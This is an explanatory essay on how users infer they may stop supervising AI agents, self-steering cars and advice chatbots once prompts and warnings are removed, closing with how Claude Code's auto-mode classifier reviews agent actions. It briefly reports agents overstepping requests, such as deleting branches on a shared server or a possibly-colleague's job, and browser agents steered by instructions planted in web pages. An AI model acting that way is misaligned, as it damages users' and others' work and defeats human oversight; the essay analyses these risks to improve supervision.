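# What users infer when an AI system stops asking for human supervision

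## Systems that act while a person remains responsible

Many AI systems now act on their own while a person stays responsible for watching them. One is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and Claude Code edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer to carry it out. In March 2026 it stopped by default for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic changed the default in August, as its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, and most commands in a new session now run without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did before. A programmer who spent the spring approving commands one at a time may now go an hour without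 an approval request, and has to decide whether to keep watching. In a terminal, Claude Code shows a notice about the new setting once, at the top of the first session it affects. After that, a few words in the status bar name the current mode.

Supervision means watching what a system does, with the ability and the duty to step in. The programmer's question comes up wherever a system starts to require less supervision. Most cases involve cars that steer themselves while a driver watches, AI agents such as Claude Code, or chatbots that answer medical or legal questions. In each setting, a company can make its product's requests for supervision less frequent, soften its warnings or remove its disclaimers. Users may then come to believe, without being told, that they can stop supervising, a belief called inferred permission.

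### Level 2 driving

The standard vocabulary for automated driving comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and the boundary that matters for supervision is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the human is still the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, states that this holds even when the driver is not steering or using the pedals, and that the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must take over when the system requests it. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited area, and Level 5 needs none anywhere. A chart in *Levels of Automation*, from the US vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes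 the boundary as a change from "you drive, you monitor" to "system drives".

Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* sets out how a driver must supervise a Level 1 system, which handles either steering or speed. The driver watches the system and intervenes when safety requires it, decides when to switch it on and off, and takes over the whole task immediately if necessary. The job is much the same at Level 2. *Levels of Automation*, from the carmakers' association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, adds that a Level 2 driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". A Level 2 driver can't wait for a request to take over, as a Level 3 driver can, because the request may never come.

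A car's capabilities alone do not determine its automation level. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* reports that Mercedes is bringing to the United States a system that will drive through city streets from a starting point to a destination. The system is still Level 2, because the driver has to pay attention and keep hands on the wheel. On an uneventful trip, little in the car's behaviour would show who was in charge, a problem that Tesla's driver assistance raised years earlier. NHTSA tells buyers that every vehicle now on sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention at all times.

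SAE assigns levels by the role that the system's design expects a person to play, regardless of what that person actually does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control "still has the role of driver" and is neglecting it. The driver's duty continues despite the neglect, and the same reasoning applies to agents and chatbots.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as editing files or sending email, to complete a task. Agents have no industry-wide standard comparable to the SAE standard. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes a scale based on the user's role, with five levels of increasing autonomy for the agent. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work, and a consultant gives direction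 and feedback. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The essay treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from capability, so the same model with the same tools can consult its user at every step or run alone.

In Claude Code, the user makes much of that choice by selecting a permission mode, which determines which actions need approval. In manual mode, the user must approve most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions "instead of you", as Anthropic puts it. The general name for this is automatic review.

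Users remain responsible for an AI system's actions even when they no longer review each one. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, the user is responsible for all actions the service takes on their behalf and should not rely on them without independent confirmation. In August 2026, Anthropic's security documentation also made users responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands "before approval". That wording fits sessions in which the agent asks for approval. It is less clear about the user's remaining duty, meaning what they must still check or do, when an agent runs fifty commands without asking. Anthropic partly answers this elsewhere by advising users to keep reviewing sensitive operations and high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

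An agent's supervisor watches mainly for overreach, an action that goes beyond what the task called for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", branches being parallel versions of a project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. A supervisor can read such a command and refuse it before it runs, or review the changes afterwards and reverse them. Reviewing afterwards is far less tiring, but it fails when the action cannot be reversed. For agents that operate a web browser, Anthropic advises users to stop the task at once if the agent opens unexpected sites, moves to unrelated topics or requests sensitive information, since an attacker may have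 planted instructions in a page it read.

### Chatbots that give advice

A chatbot can answer a question about a drug, but only the user can act on the answer, so supervising the chatbot means judging the answer first. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate ChatGPT's output for accuracy and fitness for their purpose, with human review where appropriate, and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. OpenAI makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the same evaluation. It also prohibits using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, reads that rule as an open attempt to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user.

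Checking a chatbot's answers is probably the hardest of the three kinds of supervision. A driver can see the truck ahead, and a programmer can usually read the command, but someone who asks a chatbot about two medicines often does so because they could not spot a wrong answer. That person has to check with a pharmacist or a reliable reference, and has to know that the check is needed. A contract can assign this duty without giving the person any means of doing it. Few users will have read the contract anyway, and most infer from the product whether they need to check.

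### Prompts, reminders, warnings and caveats

Products call for supervision through a handful of signals, which do different jobs.

A confirmation prompt is a request for the user to approve or refuse a single action, which the system does not take until the user answers.

An attention reminder is a signal for a driver to look at the road or hold the wheel. Its purpose is to keep the driver attentive, and the driver has no pending decision to make when it sounds. China will require these reminders in Level 2 cars under a compulsory standard due to take effect in January 2027. According to *L2强标落地* (王, 2026), the car must issue a reminder once the driver's hands have been off the wheel for five seconds, and a stronger warning if the driver has not responded within ten. Repeated violations lock the driver out of the system for at least half an hour.

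Warnings inform users of a particular hazard, such as the car drifting out of its lane. Caveats, placed inside or beside an answer, inform users of its limits, for example by advising them to consult a doctor. A caveat needs no response, so the company that wrote it cannot easily tell whether anyone read and understood it.

In practice, approving an agent's actions overlaps with monitoring them. A confirmation prompt is meant to get a decision from the user, but it also displays the command, and for many users that may be the only time they see what the agent is doing. When a company removes the prompt, users lose both the chance to reject the command and this view of the agent's work.

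### Fatigue, complacency and inferred permission

People stop checking for several reasons, and from the outside the reasons look alike.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal that seldom matters. Approval fatigue is habituation to confirmation prompts. After seeing many of them, people review each one less carefully. Automation complacency has more to do with trust in the system than with its signals. Phil Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, writes in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that people supervising automation that works well watch diligently for a fairly short time, then come to over-trust it and react more slowly when something goes wrong. He notes that even trained operators have trouble attending to boring tasks, which researchers have known since about 1950.

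Inferred permission differs from fatigue and complacency because the user believes that checking is no longer their job. A tired user knows they are supposed to read the command but does it badly. A complacent driver knows they are supposed to watch the road but thinks it unlikely to matter in the next minute. Of the three, only the user who has inferred permission would say no if asked whether checking is still up to them. Koopman likewise treats drivers' misunderstanding of what the system is as a separate problem from complacency.

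Records of behaviour alone rarely show which of these is at work. For example, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with an agent, and replaced the text of one permission prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for testers who had already seen fifty or more prompts. The two rates come from different people, and fast clickers may have been more common among those who reached fifty prompts. The testers also had no project of their own at stake. With those reservations, the drop is what approval fatigue would produce. It is not evidence that testers inferred permission from the agent's silence, because the agent never stopped asking.

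The difference matters because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Showing fewer prompts is a sensible way to treat fatigue, since users are more likely to read each remaining prompt properly. But for a user inclined to infer permission, fewer prompts cause the mistake, and the remedy is to say plainly what the user must still check. Neither remedy works very well against complacency, which is why cars have attention reminders. One state can also turn into another. A person who has clicked through prompts for months without harm may conclude, when the prompts disappear, that they never mattered.

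The inference is sometimes correct. A driver who moves from a Level 2 feature to a Level 3 one is allowed to stop watching the road until the car requests a takeover, and an agent's automatic review does take over part of the checking. Users go wrong when they overestimate how much of the duty has moved to the system.

### The deployer's problem

The deployer is the organisation that makes a system available to users and decides what it asks and tells them. (The EU's AI Act uses the word more narrowly, for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity.) If deployers keep every prompt, users stop reading them. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and although most of those commands were probably harmless, the company suspects that many people were approving by reflex. But users may also infer something the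 deployer didn't intend when prompts are removed.

A deployer that wants to cut back all the same has a series of tasks, roughly in this order:

1. Work out what a user could reasonably conclude from a missing prompt.
2. Choose which approvals an agent can stop requesting.
3. Anticipate how the agent's users will behave once approvals are rare.
4. In a car, decide how far attention reminders can relax while the driver still has to supervise.
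5. Make sure that the product's name and advertising do not suggest that it needs no supervisor.
6. In a chatbot, decide which caveats to shorten or drop.
7. Tell users what they must still check.
8. Test whether they understood, and respond if they did not.

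## Working out what a missing prompt tells the user

When a programmer updates Claude Code and it stops asking before running commands, they may not know why. The notice explaining the change appears only once, and many people will have typed their first instruction before reading it. They then have to guess why it stopped asking, and several guesses are plausible.

### Five readings

A user may infer that the system has become more reliable. This is correct if the mistakes that the prompt used to catch have become rare in that user's work. A better average score isn't enough to show this, because an agent can improve greatly at common programming languages and stay poor with a company's in-house tools. A user who is wrong about this usually still regards checking as their job but does less of it, so the error looks like complacency, and they notice trouble late.

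Another user may conclude that the action is now permitted. Suppose an agent used to ask before uploading files to a shared server and now uploads them without asking. If the user's employer has approved such uploads, the conclusion is right. Often, though, only the software's restrictions have changed. The employer's rules and the client's confidentiality terms still apply, and the user lets the agent break one of them.

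A user may also take a missing prompt to mean that someone else is checking. This is partly true when review is automatic, but a reviewer that looks for dangerous commands may pass a harmless command that does the wrong job. A user who assumes the reviewer catches both problems won't check for either. A chatbot user can make the same mistake when there is no reviewer, by assuming that a doctor approved the answers before the company dropped its caveats.

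A more drastic reading is that responsibility has moved to the maker. This is true of a Level 3 car while the system is driving, but seldom of agents and chatbots, because their terms of use usually leave responsibility with the user, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Users who believe it anyway will feel free to stop checking, and may learn that they were responsible only after something has gone wrong.

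Finally, the user may decide that the prompts were only ever a nuisance. That's fair for the many prompts that nearly everyone approves and that rarely stop anything harmful, because they aren't worth the attention they take. But a deployer that cuts back usually keeps the prompts it considers important, and a user who sees all prompts as a nuisance will click through those too.

Both readings can be true. Anthropic's change to Claude Code replaced prompts that people were approving by reflex, and it also gave the user's job of approving actions to a second model, so a user who picked only one explanation would be partly right.

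### Why silence carries information

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, an expectation he described in a set of maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners constantly draw conclusions from this maxim. For example, someone who hears "I read some of the contract" infers that the speaker did not read all of it, because a cooperative speaker who had would have said so.

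An agent that asks for approval creates a similar expectation. After months of these requests, its user has learned that the agent asks before taking consequential steps. When a command runs without a request, the user naturally assumes the agent would have asked if the step had needed attention.

Linguists have put this kind of reasoning into a formula, which Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, set out as

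L(p | u) ∝ S(u | p) × P(p).

Here u is what the speaker said and p is something the speaker might have meant. P(p) is how plausible p seemed beforehand, and S(u | p) is how likely a speaker who meant p would be to say u. The listener's belief in p, L(p | u), is proportional to the product of the two. The formula also works when u is a silence, provided that the listener has some idea of when the speaker would have spoken.

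Das and colleagues tested whether people reason this way about a machine. Their 114 participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers for four simulated drones and clicked any value that became critical, with help from a spoken assistant. A briefing before each scene covered some of the upcoming problems. For about half the participants, the assistant described every problem in full. For the others, it left out details it calculated they could fill in themselves, so it might say "battery low" without giving the drone's number. Participants' first clicks were correct 92.7% of the time, whereas a listener relying only on the shortened messages would have picked a correct value 29% of the time.

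So people do infer what a machine leaves out, at least when they have accurate information to work from. These participants had that information from the briefing. A user whose agent stops prompting after an update has had no briefing and has to guess what the missing prompts mean.

Das and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an earlier experiment, in which people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought ChatGPT had written it than when they thought a person had, even though they rated ChatGPT as highly capable. This tendency may limit what users infer from an agent's own behaviour. But users may also attribute a missing prompt to the company that decided when the agent should ask. Users who attribute it to the agent mistakenly think the agent was sure of the command, while those who attribute it to the company mistakenly think the company must have tested such cases.

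### Defaults as advice

When a company changes which setting applies unless the user picks another, it changes a default, and researchers have directly tested what people infer from defaults. In 2006 Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein published a set of studies on organ donation and retirement plans. In one study, participants acted as policymakers and chose whether citizens would be organ donors unless they opted out, or non-donors unless they opted in. Participants who were willing to donate, and who thought others should, were more likely to make donation the default. In another study, participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen. They treated it as an implicit recommendation, inferring that a policymaker who made donation the default was more likely to be a donor and to think that people ought to donate.

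*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, reproduced all three of the studies it repeated. It also added a condition with no default, in which participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitude. They saw a default of not enrolling people as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling them was. If that asymmetry holds for agents, users may see a setting that makes the agent stop and ask as neutral, and one that lets it go ahead as an endorsement. However, these studies mainly measured what people thought the policymaker believed, which does not show that they acted on it.

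McKenzie, Liersch and Sher argue in *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust* that such inferences are at least partly rational, because the people who set defaults tend to choose them in ways that convey relevant information. By that reasoning, a user who takes the new default in Claude Code as Anthropic's advice is probably correct. The mistake is to treat advice to let the agent run without stopping as advice to leave its work unread, a distinction that a default cannot convey.

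### What happens to the unmarked items

Deployers rarely remove every prompt, and the actions that still trigger one change how users see the actions that don't. The best evidence for this comes from news headlines.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 24 headlines, half of them false, to 5,271 Americans recruited online. A control group saw the headlines without warnings. The rest saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the twelve false headlines. The warning lowered belief in the headlines that carried it, from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale of perceived accuracy from 0 to 1. It also raised belief in the other false headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229, and in the true headlines by about as much. Readers had apparently taken the missing warning as a sign that a headline had passed a check. These shifts are small, but with so many participants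 they are unlikely to be due to chance.

A second study used blunter labels and asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. The control group would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. A second group saw "FALSE" stamped in red on three-quarters of the false headlines, and would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones but 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines. That group would consider sharing 26.9% of the unstamped false headlines, slightly less than the control group.

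The experimenters also asked participants what they had made of the unstamped headlines. Few studies in this literature do this, and the answers are evidence about participants' reasons as well as their behaviour. With only "FALSE" stamps in use, 38.3% believed that fact-checkers had checked and verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 16.0% with both stamps.

David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told MIT News that the inference is "actually perfectly rational", and the numbers in the second study support this. Half of all the headlines were true. After the experimenters stamped twelve of the sixteen false ones, sixteen of the twenty unstamped headlines were true, or 80%. Readers were therefore right, on average, to trust unstamped headlines more, but they also gave more trust to the four that were false. An agent that asks before deleting files but runs everything else unprompted could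 have the same effect. The commands it runs without asking are safer as a group, so users may also trust a harmful one among them.

Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fact-checkers tag fewer than about a third of false headlines, warnings will on balance increase belief in false news. (The coefficients from their first study put the break-even point nearer a quarter.) That fraction can't be assumed to hold for prompts, but the same tradeoff applies. Marking some items helps people judge those items but makes them more trusting of the unmarked ones, so the net effect depends on how many harmful items go unmarked.

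Research on labels for AI-generated content has since found something similar. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge 24 social media posts, which paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. Participants in the labelling groups knew that the platform labelled images that might be AI-generated. The labels made them less likely to believe false claims with AI images, as intended. But these participants also became more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and more hesitant to believe true claims with labelled images.

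That result goes further than the one on headlines, because the label described only how the picture was made, yet participants treated its absence as evidence about truth. Users can make the same mistake with agents. A permission rule usually depends on the type of action, such as writing a file or reaching the network, and not on whether the action is what the user meant. An agent can therefore overreach using only types of action that no longer need approval.

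Other work suggests that people infer something from a missing label or prompt when they have a contrasting case in mind. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) assigned 1,601 Americans to read policy messages with an AI label, a human-expert label or no label, and found no significant difference in how much the messages persuaded them. People who got no label probably had no reason to expect one, so its absence meant nothing to them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment on Airbnb profiles in which an AI attribution lowered trust only when readers believed they were looking at a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles.

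### Silence from someone with an interest

Unlike fact-checkers, who have no obvious stake in a headline, a company that sells an agent has a stake in how reliable its customers think the agent is. Economists have a well-known argument about silence from interested parties. In it, a seller knows a product's quality, from 1 to 5, and can reveal it or keep quiet but cannot lie. A seller with a 5 will reveal it. Buyers then know that a quiet seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 gains by revealing it too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, so buyers should conclude that a seller who stays quiet has a 1.

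Real buyers don't go that far. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game of this kind, in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information, unless they got feedback round after round.

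The concern with a missing prompt is what the deployer leaves unsaid when removing it. A deployer that has measured how often its agent goes wrong without supervision can publish the figure or leave it out, and most users will not treat a missing figure as bad news. They also don't get the steady feedback that made receivers warier, since an hour in which nothing went wrong can look the same to them as an hour in which they missed something.

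The headline readers correctly took a checker's silence as mildly good news, while the receivers in this game underestimated how bad a sign an interested party's silence is. Both tendencies push a supervisor towards trusting the machine more.

### Compliance and reliance

Engineers who study people and machines use two terms from Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* to describe how people respond to a warning system. For a cockpit light that warns a pilot of ice in the carburettor, compliance means acting when the light comes on, and reliance means not acting when it stays off, on the assumption that there is no ice.

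*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes responding to a warning and trusting its absence as somewhat independent, with different factors affecting each. A pilot who gets many false alarms may start to ignore the warning light but still trust it when it is off. A record of how users answer prompts, such as an approval rate, is therefore a poor guide to what they will do when no prompt appears.

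Researchers can measure reliance by having people look for problems first unaided and then with the system, and comparing how readily each person calls something a problem. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measures this readiness with the cut-off *c* from signal detection theory. The usual formula is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where H is the share of real problems that a person flags, F is the share of harmless cases they flag, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve.

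In an invented example, a programmer reviewing commands alone flags 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones, which gives a c of 0. When a reviewing system has raised no warning, they flag only 50% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, and c rises to 0.82. The programmer can still tell good commands from bad about as well as before, but now wants much stronger evidence before objecting. The rise in c measures their reliance on the system.

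It is sensible for users to rely somewhat more on a system when it doesn't prompt them, since a missing prompt from a working detector is evidence that all is well. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* points out that relying on a consistently reliable system is the best strategy. Users go wrong when they rely on the system more than the detector's reliability justifies.

Users can also go wrong by relying on something that is not a detector. When Claude Code asked about nearly every command, its prompts did little to distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones, so once they were removed, the absence of a prompt did not mean a command was safe. With automatic review, a missing prompt does mean that a second model let the command through. When a car's attention reminder stays quiet, the driver can conclude at most that the car's sensors registered an attentive driver, and those sensors may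 have registered nothing about the lorry ahead.

Das and colleagues' drone experiment suggests how people perform when an assistant stops speaking. One assistant named every problem in full, ran out of speaking time, and gave at most a beep for problems that arose late in a scene. Participants caught 47.3% of those late problems, compared with 89.5% when they worked with another assistant that had saved speaking time and announced most of them. Reliance on the assistant may explain the gap, but the late problems may also have been hard to spot, and the experiment had no unassisted group to separate the two explanations.

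Reliance describes behaviour, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that neither of Meyer's terms implies a particular psychological cause. A tired user, a complacent user and a user who has inferred permission can all show the same value of c.

### A worked example

The formula for listeners can show how a missing prompt changes a user's belief. The numbers here are invented. A user considers three possible situations behind an agent's next update and assumes that exactly one is true. The agent may have become reliable enough to run these commands unchecked. The maker may have added a second model that checks them. Or the risk may not have changed, and users just find the prompts annoying. The user starts with odds of 1:1:2, in that order.

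Then the prompt disappears. The user thinks a maker would remove it with probability 0.4 if the agent had improved, 0.8 if a second model had taken over, and 0.2 if the only motive was to reduce annoyance. Multiplying the prior odds by these likelihoods gives 0.4 : 0.8 : 0.4, or 1:2:1.

| What lies behind the change | Belief before | Chance of removal | Belief after removal | Belief after an explanation |
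|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is reliable enough | 25% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| A second model checks | 25% | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| The prompts were only annoying | 50% | 20% | 25% | 93% |

Before the update, the user gave even odds that something had made their own check less necessary. Now they put it at 75%, although the maker has told them nothing. If the maker removed the prompt only because it was annoying, the user has reasoned soundly and still become more confident of something false.

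Now the maker adds a sentence: "We removed this prompt because most people clicked through it, and nothing else checks these commands." A maker would almost never write that if the agent had become reliable enough (a probability of, say, 0.05) or if a second model were checking (0.01), and quite probably would if the sentence were true (0.9). Multiplying again gives the last column, and belief that the check has become less necessary falls from 75% to 7%.

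How much a message changes the odds depends on its wording. A maker is about equally likely to write "Enjoy fewer interruptions" under all three explanations, so the message leaves the odds at 1:2:1, however prominently it is displayed. The user's conclusion also depends on the starting odds, which a product name that suggests self-sufficiency can shift before any prompt disappears.

A user who correctly concludes that a second model is checking the agent's commands still needs to know how often damage would get past it to decide whether to read the log. If one command in a thousand would do damage and the agent runs fifty an hour, damage occurs about once in twenty hours of work without a check. If the second model catches four in five of the bad commands, damage occurs about once in a hundred hours.

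The arithmetic also assumes that the user reads the sentence, remembers it and believes it. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, the instructions told participants that unstamped headlines included ones that nobody had checked, yet more than a third still took the unstamped headlines as verified. That explanation was given once, at the start, and it didn't say which unstamped headlines were verified and which were unchecked. Stamping the verified ones removed the ambiguity for each headline, and the inference then mostly disappeared.

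### From headlines to machines

The experiments on headlines, defaults and disclosure gave participants nothing to supervise. The drone experiment did make them supervisors, but it tested how well they understood alerts and caught problems, not whether they still thought watching was their job. A reader who thinks a headline has passed a fact-check has changed their view of the headline, while a driver or programmer who infers permission to stop supervising has changed their view of their own job. The headline results support the first step in that inference, that a missing mark raises confidence in whatever lacks it. The second step, from trusting the machine to believing they no longer have to supervise it, is plausible but rests on analogy.

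It is safer to assume that the direction of the effect applies to AI supervision than that its size does. The effect was barely visible with Facebook's discreet "disputed" tag and several times larger with a red stamp, so it depends heavily on how much people notice the marks. Unlike the headline readers, supervisors save themselves time and tedium if they conclude that they can stop watching, which could make the inference more attractive than it was in the laboratory.

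Timing also complicates the comparison, because participants saw marked and unmarked headlines minutes apart, whereas a user has to remember what the agent used to ask about. After the update, each uneventful week gives the user more evidence that the system is reliable, and this soon mixes with whatever they inferred on the first day. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, particularly when nobody has explained the system's behaviour.

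People who start using the system after the change never saw the prompts, so they won't wonder why the prompts disappeared. They see only a default, and the studies of organ donation and retirement plans are a better guide to how they will interpret it. A note explaining why the prompts disappeared will mean little to them, but they need to be told what to check as much as users who remember the prompts do.

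## Choosing which approvals an AI agent can stop requesting

A deployer has to decide which approvals its agent will stop requesting before it can tell users what to check. To decide, it has to go through the agent's actions and work out what each could do if it went wrong. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, which means most prompts change nothing, but an overall approval rate doesn't identify the few that matter.

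### Sorting the actions

A coding agent may request approval for actions ranging from reading and editing files to installing software, sending messages and changing live systems. For each action, the deployer needs to know how much harm a mistake would do and whether the user could undo it. Anthropic graded harm in Claude Code sessions on a scale that combines the two. A 0 is a reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 is something like deleting rows from a live service's database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. When choosing approvals, it is better to rate harm and reversibility separately, because an email to the wrong person may do little harm but can't be unsent, and a bad edit can break a project but take seconds to reverse.

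The type of action is often too coarse for deciding which approvals to drop. Uploading code to a shared repository is routine if the repository belongs to the team, but it is a leak if the repository is public. Ownership also matters. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have been a colleague's.

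Whether an action is reversible also depends on the user's setup. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, recommends letting Codex edit freely in folders under version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, and giving it read-only access to other folders. By default, Codex can't write to the directory that holds the version history, so it can't destroy the records the user needs to undo its work.

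Experienced users tend to keep approval over actions that affect other people or live systems. Anthropic interviewed customers who use auto mode daily. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses it for all coding, but switches it off when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work, and reads each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set it not to approve emails or chat messages. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks every action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. Anthropic picked these people for a promotional article, so the interviews suggest which approvals careful users keep but can't show how common the practice is.

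### Six ways to handle an action

For each entry on the list, the deployer can choose among six treatments, and most agents need several of them at once.

Asking for approval every time suits actions that are rare, harmful and hard to undo, especially when the user knows something no reviewer could, such as whether a message is going to the right client. It stops working once the prompts become common.

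**An agent can ask for approval once, on a plan, instead of before each action.** In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and proposes changes, and edits normally wait until the user approves. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with a plan, but a rejection often means "keep planning", so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Approving a plan also doesn't determine how the agent will carry it out.

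A user can set **standing rules** that allow, forbid or require a prompt for particular commands, and the software applies them without further judgment. Narrow rules work well, such as one that always allows a project's test command, but tired users write broad ones. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created a rule allowing shell commands. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command outright and another 43% whose rules do so in practice by allowing any program written in a language such as Python. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system that learns rules from a user's past decisions. Users need a way to find and revoke learned rules.

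A **sandbox** restricts which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, even if the agent tries to reach others. It doesn't require judging each command, but someone has to configure it whenever the agent needs access to something new. It also doesn't stop the agent from doing the wrong thing with the files and networks it can reach.

A second model can review an agent's actions automatically and, unlike a sandbox, consider what the user asked for. It will sometimes judge wrongly, particularly when the request was vague. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated systems missed some overreach after deliberately ambiguous instructions.

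It is reasonable to skip checks for most reading and searching within a project. Skipping them for every action is much riskier, yet 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all checks.

### When to ask during a long task

Even after a user has approved a plan, an agent may make an error at step four and build on it for another ten steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modelled when an agent should pause for the user to check its work. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents and saw a common routine. The user checks the result and, if it is wrong, goes back through the steps to find the first error, corrects it and waits while the agent redoes the rest. The model places pauses to minimise the average time this routine takes.

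Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next pause comes after step j. In simplified notation, the expected time to finish the task is

T[i, j] = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)],

where the sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

C(j) is the time the user takes to confirm the work at step j. P(i, j) is the probability that all the steps since i are correct, which is the product of their success rates. V(j) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step j. F(m) is the probability that the first error is at step m. If it is, the user spends D(m) inspecting steps to find the error and K(m) explaining the correction, then waits R(m) while the agent redoes steps m to j. The task then continues from the last good step, which takes V(m − 1). The software solves for V backwards from the last step, where there is always a check.

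In a hypothetical two-step task, confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, redoing a step takes 20, and explaining the correction takes no time. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, checking once at the end takes about 21 seconds on average, while checking after each step takes 28. If each step succeeds half the time, checking once at the end takes about 103 seconds, while checking after each step takes 90. As the agent becomes more accurate, the fastest schedule has fewer checks.

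Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. Nearly all the benefit came when errors occurred early in the task, where the schedule saved about 29% of the time. It saved about 2% when errors occurred in the middle and took 4.5% longer when they occurred late. The participants didn't try a check after every step or at fixed intervals, so the study doesn't show that people need a model to place the pauses.

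A larger experiment also supports asking early. In more than 6,000 runs, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026) gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information at different points. When the information arrived after the halfway point, the agents did worse than if they had never asked.

A deployer can't use the timing model alone to choose which approvals to keep, because the model counts only time. It treats a wrong email the same as a wrong click that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that a user who looks at the work can tell whether it is right. In their preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials, and Anthropic's testers did far worse with single commands. The model is best used for the reversible actions that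 remain after the deployer has dealt with the dangerous ones.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. At launch, users were approving 93% of prompts, and some had turned them off altogether.

Auto mode sorts actions in much the way described above. Read-only actions run without review. So do most edits inside the project, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. The classifier uses the user's messages and the agent's actions to assess whether an action could do serious harm and whether the user authorized it. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second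 pass reconsiders them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval.

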